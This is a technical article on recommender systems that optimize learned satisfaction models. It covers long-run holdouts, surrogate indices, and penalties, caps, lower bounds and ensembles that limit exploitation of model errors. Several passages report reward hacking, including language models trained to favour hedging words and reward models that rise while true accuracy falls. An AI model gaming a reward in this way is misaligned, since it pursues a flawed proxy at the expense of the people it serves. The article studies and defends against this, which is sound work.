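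Changes to content quality signals, which include satisfaction models, are one of the exceptions. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group after three months. When Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications, time spent also fell at first but was higher after a year. A short test could therefore lead a team to reject a good satisfaction signal as well as approve a bad one.

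Retention is especially slow to respond. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a ranking change on social media takes around a month to have half of its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day test would show about 15% of it, a 14-day test 28% and a three-month test 88%.

If the holdout's ranker never retrains, it gets worse as new videos arrive, which makes the new system look better. If it retrains on everyone's data, it learns from behaviour that the new system influenced. One solution is to compare the holdout with an equally large group on the new system and retrain each ranker only on its own group's data. The comparison should count everyone originally assigned, including people who have since left, because average survey scores can rise when dissatisfied users leave.

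A holdout can also show whether the feed has changed people's tastes. The team asks random members of both groups to rate the same fixed set of videos. If people on the new system rate videos about food scares higher than people in the holdout do, their tastes have probably shifted. But a holdout can't show how creators have responded, because both groups see videos from the same pool. To check for that, the team can compare the model's predictions with survey answers by upload date. If the model overrates recent videos more than it overrated older ones at the same age, creators may have learned to imitate what it rewards.

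### Checking short-term measures against long-term results

Few teams can wait months for every decision, so they look for short-term measures that predict long-term results. A *surrogate index* is a model that makes this prediction from early data. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the approach on 200 past experiments at Netflix. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also merited a launch based on the two-month data. These made up 65% of all the changes that merited a launch based on the two-month data.

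*PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a way to find groups of users for whom a proxy fails, reports that the index's 14-day predictions were consistent with 63-day outcomes 95% of the time. But if all three figures describe the same decisions, only about one change in ten deserved a launch, so a rule that rejected every change would have been right about 90% of the time.

A proxy that worked in past experiments can fail once a team starts to optimise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 had always predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, with no lasting benefit. Participants generally agreed that a proxy works only for the kinds of changes used to validate it. A satisfaction model that passed tests on old ranking changes therefore needs new long-run tests once a ranker trains on it.

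Comparing short- and long-term effects across past experiments can also mislead. If the treatment group happens to contain more active users, both effects look better, even when the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other. They also warn that confidence intervals from a surrogate index are often too narrow because they leave out errors in the index itself. Intervals from a test scored by a second satisfaction model are often too narrow for the same reason.

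Ordinary usage data is a weaker basis for validation, because active people tend to do more of everything. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour on Pinterest that preceded a lasting increase in visits by infrequent users. Clicks and saves were both positively associated with this increase, but after the researchers adjusted for how many items each person had seen, the association became negative for clicks and stayed positive for saves. Even the adjusted results are only correlations, so showing that encouraging saves brings people back would still require an experiment.

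### Symptoms and likely causes

Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the table pairs each with a follow-up check.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted satisfaction rises with κ while fresh answers fall | The ranker is exploiting the model's errors | Review the items that rose most |
| AUC is high, but the match part doesn't predict answers | The model has mostly learned who rates generously | Compare predictions and answers within each user |
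| The effective number of items falls sharply | The item part dominates training | Survey people about items that gained and lost views |
| The second model reports a gain, but survey answers don't | Both models share an error, or there are too few answers | Calculate the survey's confidence interval, then pay for more answers |
| Survey scores and response rates both change | Different people are answering | Pay a random sample in each group to respond |
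| The model overrates recent uploads more than older ones | Creators are imitating features that score well | Review recent uploads with high predictions |
| People on the new system rate the same videos higher than the holdout does | The feed has changed people's tastes | Ask what they want to see more and less of, and compare with earlier answers |
| Engagement rises in the first weeks and later falls below the holdout's | The feed attracts clicks but disappoints people over time | Compare survey answers and departures month by month |

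## Limiting the exploitation

### Small weights and caps

The simplest way to limit exploitation is to give the satisfaction model less influence. With a small alignment weight (κ), an overrated item can overtake only items that would otherwise score slightly higher. However, accurate predictions also change the ranking less.

A cap limits how much an item can gain from a very high prediction, as Meta's fixed boost does. Suppose a platform counts every prediction above 0.85 as 0.85. A careless video that satisfies 60% of its viewers but has a prediction of 0.97 is then overrated by 25 points instead of 37. But a careful video with an accurate prediction of 0.95 also counts as 0.85, so the ranker treats the two the same. The cap also doesn't correct the overrating of a video that satisfies 50% of its viewers but has a prediction of 0.80.

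Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, tested reward caps on language models. They trained reward models mostly on pairs of answers in which the better one followed instructions correctly. In the remaining pairs, both answers did the task equally well, and the preferred one hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Capping extreme rewards worked well when 10% of the pairs favoured hedging, but at 20% it severely harmed performance on the task. The researchers suggest that when more of a reward is exploitable, capping it can harm performance on the main goal instead of limiting the exploit.

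One proposed method gives the same reward to answers whose scores are too close to distinguish. It runs the reward model four times with random parts of the network switched off, measures how much each score varies, and groups answers whose scores probably don't differ by a meaningful amount. In 10 of 24 comparisons, this beat training on the raw scores by more than a standard deviation, and it was never clearly worse. Training took about 15% longer. Applied to a satisfaction model, the method might give videos scored 0.80 and 0.81 the same reward, so training would no longer optimize for a difference that may be pure error, but large errors would still affect the rewards.

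### Stopping early

In the same hedging experiments, the language models first got better at following instructions during training and then got worse. A team can save a copy of the ranker at regular intervals, collect fresh survey answers on the items each copy recommends, and keep the copy that scores best. This requires a new set of answers for every copy, and with only a few hundred answers each, the best score may be due to chance.

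Early stopping also only suits systems whose training ends. Google's and Kuaishou's recommenders keep learning from new data, and a ranker frozen at its best point would soon have no training data on recent videos. These systems need a limit inside the training objective.

### KL penalties

The usual limit is a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy π₀, such as the recommender the platform already runs. Training then aims to

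maximise average predicted reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(i) · ln( π(i) / π₀(i) )

where the sum runs over all items and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this goal multiplies each item's old probability by exp(rᵢ / β), where rᵢ is its predicted reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two items were equally likely before and one has a predicted satisfaction 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the policy shows that item 7.4 times as often as the other, and with β = 0.5 only 1.5 times as often.

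*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) proves that the policy for a given β earns the highest predicted reward of any policy that moves no further from π₀. Choosing β therefore limits how far the recommender may move. But the proof concerns predicted reward, and all of that movement can be toward items whose reward is overestimated.

The evidence that a stronger penalty limits exploitation is mixed. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a language model that solved 47.2% of the problems in a mathematics test before training. With one reward model, training lowered this to 39.5% when the penalty strength β was 0.01, but raised it slightly, to 48.5%, when β was 0.05. With another reward model, accuracy after training averaged about 20% at either strength. In Li and colleagues' experiments, making the penalty ten times as strong also did little against exposure collapse.

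Heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty useless, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* also proves that loosening the penalty can still lead to high true reward when errors have light tails. The paper measures the tails of existing reward models for language and finds them consistent with light-tailed errors, though such errors can still do a lot of harm.

### Chi-squared penalties on occupancy

*Correlated Proxies* argues for changing the penalty in two ways. One is to replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy does something that was once rare:

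χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) = Σ μ² / μ₀ − 1

Suppose the trusted policy shows a certain video once in a million recommendations. The table gives both divergences when the new policy shows it more often and leaves the relative frequencies of the other videos unchanged.

| New frequency | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |

The other change is to compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, μ and μ₀, instead of their individual choices. An occupancy measure records how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. This matters when small changes add up. In the paper's simulation of insulin dosing, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step, because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. Each dose looked almost normal, but the simulated patients' blood sugar went far outside the healthy range.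 A recommender that shows an anxious user slightly more food scares each day could drift in the same way.

The two kinds of comparison are identical for a ranker that treats each recommendation as a separate decision with no later consequences, so only the change from KL to chi-squared would matter.

The paper's guarantee starts from r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across everything the trusted policy does. If each reward is measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

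true gain ≥ (1 / r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises predicted satisfaction by 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.36, true satisfaction rises by at least 0.18 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the lower bound is −0.13, so satisfaction might have fallen. The same formula sets the penalty strength, which is lower for a more accurate proxy. Training subtracts λ · √χ² from the proxy reward, where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the trusted policy.

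The guarantee has two conditions. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward under the trusted policy, and the new policy can only do things the trusted policy sometimes does. Survey answers about the current feed give an estimate of the correlation r, though nonresponse can bias it. The second condition is harder for a recommender to meet, because a ranker that always shows the highest-scoring items never shows most of the collection. A trusted policy that shows some random items meets the condition, but promoting one of those rare items then makes χ² very large. The guarantee only identifies changes that can't have made things worse, so it doesn't show that a better policy exists.

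The researchers tested the penalties on four realistic tasks. The table gives the true reward for each method at its best penalty strength, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
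| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty did far worse than the trusted policy every time. Either penalty prevented most of the damage, and the chi-squared penalty on occupancy had the best result of the four policies on each task. Most of the advantage on glucose came from using occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. The researchers chose each penalty strength using the true reward, which a platform can't do without many survey answers. However, the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

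The main difficulty is estimating the divergence. Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly for a large system, so the researchers train another network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimate the divergence from its output. Errors in that network weaken the penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the earlier method's worst-case guarantee weak. They instead train against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation r. In the example with χ² = 0.36, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.18 to 0.20. Their policies had better worst-case results than the earlier method's policies in five simulated environments. The condition on unfamiliar actions still applies, because the worst possible reward has no lower limit for actions the trusted policy never takes.

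### Ranking by a lower bound

Distance penalties treat every unfamiliar choice alike, even if the satisfaction model has good evidence about it. An alternative is to discount predictions that are uncertain. The simplest version ranks items by

lower bound = prediction − k · standard deviation

Suppose a new video about supplements has a predicted satisfaction of 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.15 because few similar videos have survey answers. A cooking video has a prediction of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03. With k = 1, the lower bounds are 0.70 and 0.77, so the cooking video ranks higher, as it does for any k above about 0.42.

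If both predictions were right on average, this choice would lose five points of satisfaction. The argument for the bound is that an uncertain item at the top of a long list is more likely to be there because its satisfaction was overestimated. Among 100 candidates, the largest overestimate is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, which is 0.38 for predictions as uncertain as the supplement video's and 0.08 for those like the cooking video's.

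*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) explains that a system that learns only from old records should favour options it can be sure of, because it can't test the uncertain ones. A system that learns from its own experiments often does better by favouring uncertain options, because trying them provides information. The paper cites Jeunen and Goethals (2021), who applied lower bounds to a reward model and found that this robustly improved recommendations.

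Ranking by a lower bound puts new videos and videos for minority interests at a disadvantage. Their predictions are uncertain, so the ranker rarely shows them, and they never get the survey answers that would make the predictions more certain. Reserving a small share of recommendations for these videos allows the system to collect those answers. A lower bound also can't correct an error that the standard deviation doesn't reflect. If satisfied people answer surveys more often, for example, the predictions will be too high, and collecting more answers will shrink the standard deviation without correcting them.

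### FlexRec and UAME

Uncertainty can also change how much a ranker learns from each example. Two recent systems use it in opposite ways.

Pan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *FlexRec*, give less weight to uncertain rewards. Their recommender is a language model that puts 30 candidates in order. A small network predicts how much of each video a user would watch, along with the variance of that prediction. For each user, the language model proposes several rankings, and the variance v of a ranking's reward is the sum of the variances of its items. Each ranking's effect on training is then multiplied by

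c = min( (1 / v) / average of 1 / v, 1 )

If four rankings have variances of 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, their weights are 1, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.44. Because the weights are capped at 1, the method can only slow learning down.

The researchers tested the weighting on KuaiRec, a public short-video dataset, keeping 10% of each user's interactions. Over the first five places, the weighting raised NDCG, which gives more credit to relevant items placed nearer the top, from 0.566 to 0.595. The share of relevant items in those places rose from 0.280 to 0.319, but mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.831 to 0.825. Without the weighting, the recommender improved quickly and then got worse, which the researchers attribute to accumulating errors in the predicted rewards.

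These are offline results, and the reward is viewing time, not satisfaction. The variances also correlated only weakly with the squared error, at 0.30 on KuaiRec and 0.13 on a dataset of film ratings. Some of the benefit may come simply from smaller training steps, which a comparison with randomly shuffled weights could test.

Shao and colleagues give uncertain examples more weight in UAME, a training method that they added to Kuaishou's rankers EMER and EASQ. UAME predicts a score μ and a variance σ² for each video. It estimates the probability that video i should rank above video j as

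P(i above j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The training labels come from predictions of behaviours such as watching, liking and sharing, and these often conflict. One video may have a higher predicted watch time and another more predicted shares. Conflicting labels push the scores in opposite directions, and the variance rises. UAME then weights each pair by its combined variance, from 0 for the least uncertain pair in a batch to 2 for the most uncertain. The researchers reason that pairs on which every behaviour agrees are easy to learn and would otherwise dominate training.

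The model can also lower its loss by raising the variance without improving the ranking, which is a small case of reward hacking inside one of the remedies. Suppose the model scores the wrong video one point higher. With a combined variance of 1, the loss on that pair is 1.84. Raising the variance to 100 cuts the loss to 0.78, although the order is still wrong. Shao and colleagues recognised this shortcut and added a penalty of ln(1 + σᵢ² + σⱼ²). A penalty weight of 0.02 worked best, and both zero and larger values gave worse results.

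UAME improved every measure in two seven-day A/B tests, each on 5% of Kuaishou's main traffic.

| Measure | Added to EMER | Added to EASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.030% | +0.221% |
| Time in the app | +0.050% | +0.074% |
| Likes | +0.939% | +1.349% |
| Shares | +1.325% | +1.598% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.009% | +0.015% |

All of these measure behaviour. The evidence about satisfaction comes from an offline test on EASQ's survey answers, in which NDCG for the first five places rose from 0.375 to 0.408. On three million samples, the model's uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the disagreement between behaviour and survey answers.

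The two methods can both be right because they deal with different kinds of uncertainty. FlexRec addresses predicted rewards that may be unreliable, for example because the user has rated nothing similar, while UAME addresses signals that are each well measured but disagree. More data would make FlexRec's rewards more reliable but wouldn't settle whether a video that people watch to the end and never share is better than one they share after ten seconds. Applying FlexRec's rule to conflicting signals would make the ranker learn least from the cases where behaviour and satisfaction diverge, and applying UAME's rule to unreliable rewards would make it learn most from the least reliable labels.

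In practice the two are hard to separate. Both systems learn their variances from the same data as their predictions, so neither variance directly measures uncertainty due to limited data. A network can predict a small variance for an item because its training data contained nothing like it.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that predict the same thing. Averaging their predictions cancels errors that differ between models, and the spread of the predictions gives another estimate of uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab give a formula for the number of independent models an ensemble is equivalent to. Dividing one model's error variance by that number gives v, the variance of the average's error. They also prove that, when a platform picks the best of K candidates and the errors have light tails, the average overestimate of the winner is at most √(2v · ln K), apart from any error that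 affects all candidates equally. The table applies both formulas to 1,000 candidates and an ensemble of five models, each with an error standard deviation of 0.10.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average's error | Typical disagreement between models | Limit on the winner's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.063 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.36 |

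As the models come to share more errors, their average gets worse but they agree more closely. A team that used their disagreement as the standard deviation in a lower bound would therefore subtract less from the average as it became less accurate.

Experiments on language models show the same limit. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were harder to exploit than single models, even though all members shared some errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble made training smoother, but late in training the reward it gave kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell, just as with a single evaluator. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models reduce reward hacking, and adds that models tuned from the same base model tend to share mistakes.

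Five satisfaction heads on one engagement network would need little extra compute, but they would all share that network's blind spots. Five separate networks would take up to five times as much compute to train and run. An ensemble is likely to be more useful if its members learn from different evidence. For example, one could be trained on in-feed answers, one on answers from a paid panel, and one on surveys sent the next day.

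### Surveying what the feed now shows

Once a ranker trains on the satisfaction model's predictions, survey answers about the old feed provide little information about the items the ranker now shows. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit on overestimates to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay calibrated given everything the search has found so far. A ranker that keeps retraining is a search of this kind. The most direct way to restore calibration is to survey people regularly about the current items and retrain the satisfaction model on their answers.

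Suppose a platform collects 1,000 survey answers a day, and its ranker starts promoting a group of videos that are predicted to satisfy 85% of viewers but satisfy only 55%. If these videos get 5% of all views, the platform receives about 350 answers about them in a week. That is enough to estimate their satisfaction rate to within about five points, so retraining can correct most of the error. If they get 0.1% of views, the platform receives only about seven answers in a week. To collect more, it could show the survey ten times as often on the items that have risen fastest, and give each of those answers a tenth of the normal weight to keep the overall average correct.

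Refreshing the model with new answers means interrupting users more often, and the model still always lags behind the ranker. Refreshing corrects a large error quickly, but errors spread over thousands of small groups of videos can persist for months. It also cannot correct misleading answers. If people who dislike the feed stop responding, or if the feed has made them easier to please, fresh answers will confirm the model's mistakes.

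### Rewards from observed outcomes

A platform can also reduce its dependence on the satisfaction model by scoring items partly on what users do. An observed dismissal can't be a prediction error. Suppose the scare story has a predicted satisfaction of 0.85 and a dismissal rate of 8%, while the explainer has a predicted satisfaction of 0.80 and a dismissal rate of 1%. Subtracting the dismissal rates gives 0.77 and 0.79, so the explainer ranks higher without any change to the predictions.

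The exact-match reward, which avoided exposure collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments, also relies on what people actually did. In *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) refine this kind of reward by penalising a wrong recommendation more when the recommender was more confident in it. They report more stable training and better accuracy. But both rewards count every item except the recorded choice as wrong, including items the person would have liked more but never saw.

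Kuaishou compared learned and observed rewards in live tests of its recommender OneRec. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the earlier version's reward model as susceptible to reward hacking. That version could also generate and score new recommendations for only 1% of users, because doing so took so much computation. Once the system served everyone, Kuaishou could train it on users' real responses.

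| Measure | Reward model | Real feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Videos viewed | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |

Real feedback did at least as well as the reward model on every measure, but all three are measures of engagement, and the feedback signal itself takes viewing duration into account. The combination had the smallest gain in watch time, so a mixture isn't automatically better than its parts. A reward from observed behaviour avoids the satisfaction model's errors but brings back the original problem that people watch things they aren't glad to have seen. The observed part of a mixed reward should therefore come more from dismissals, dislikes and real survey answers than from viewing time.

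### Hard limits on complaints and harm

In a weighted sum, a high enough satisfaction score can outweigh a penalty for harm. Suppose a video has a predicted satisfaction of 0.90 and a 30% chance of breaking the platform's rules. If the formula subtracts 0.2 times that chance, the video scores 0.84 and ranks above a harmless one that scores 0.80. A filter that removes every video with a chance above 10% would exclude it regardless of its satisfaction score.

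Limits can also apply to the whole feed. The platform sets a maximum complaint rate c and trains on

predicted satisfaction − λ · (complaint rate − c)

raising λ while complaints exceed c and lowering it towards zero when they don't. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) treats short-video recommendation as a problem with several such constraints. It points out that searching for good fixed values of λ is expensive because reinforcement learning takes so long to train. Trying five values for each of three constraints would take 125 training runs.

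Complaint limits suit a platform with few survey answers because every view counts towards the complaint rate. If users report one view in 10,000, an A/B test needs about 16 million views per group to detect a 10% relative rise.

Filters also remove harmless items, such as war reporting or frank medical videos, and loosening the threshold lets more harmful ones through. *Correlated Proxies* notes that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the right limits. The harm predictions also contain errors, and a strongly optimized ranker will tend to promote harmful items that the filter misses. The average complaint rate can stay within its limit while a small vulnerable group fares much worse, so the platform should check the limit separately for new users, teenagers and people who rarely report problems.

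### Where to start with few survey answers

A team that collects a few hundred answers a day can't afford every remedy, and some of them need more data than the satisfaction model itself. A sensible order is:

1. Set the content filters and the complaint limit before using any satisfaction predictions. They rely on data the platform already has.
2. Add the predictions as a small, capped score adjustment, and choose its size with answers from a paid panel.
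3. Direct more surveys to the items that rise most, and refit the satisfaction model on the answers every week or two.
4. Train several small models on different samples of answers and rank by a lower bound, with a share of the feed reserved for items that have few answers. Before relying on the bound, check that the uncertain predictions really do have larger errors.
5. Train the ranker on the predictions only after the adjusted feed has raised real survey answers in an A/B test. From then on, include dismissals in the reward, penalise distance from the current ranker, and keep saved copies to return to.
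6. Leave occupancy penalties and UAME's weighting until the ranker plans over many steps or learns from many conflicting signals. Both add networks or outputs that need checking themselves, and a team with few answers has little to check them with.
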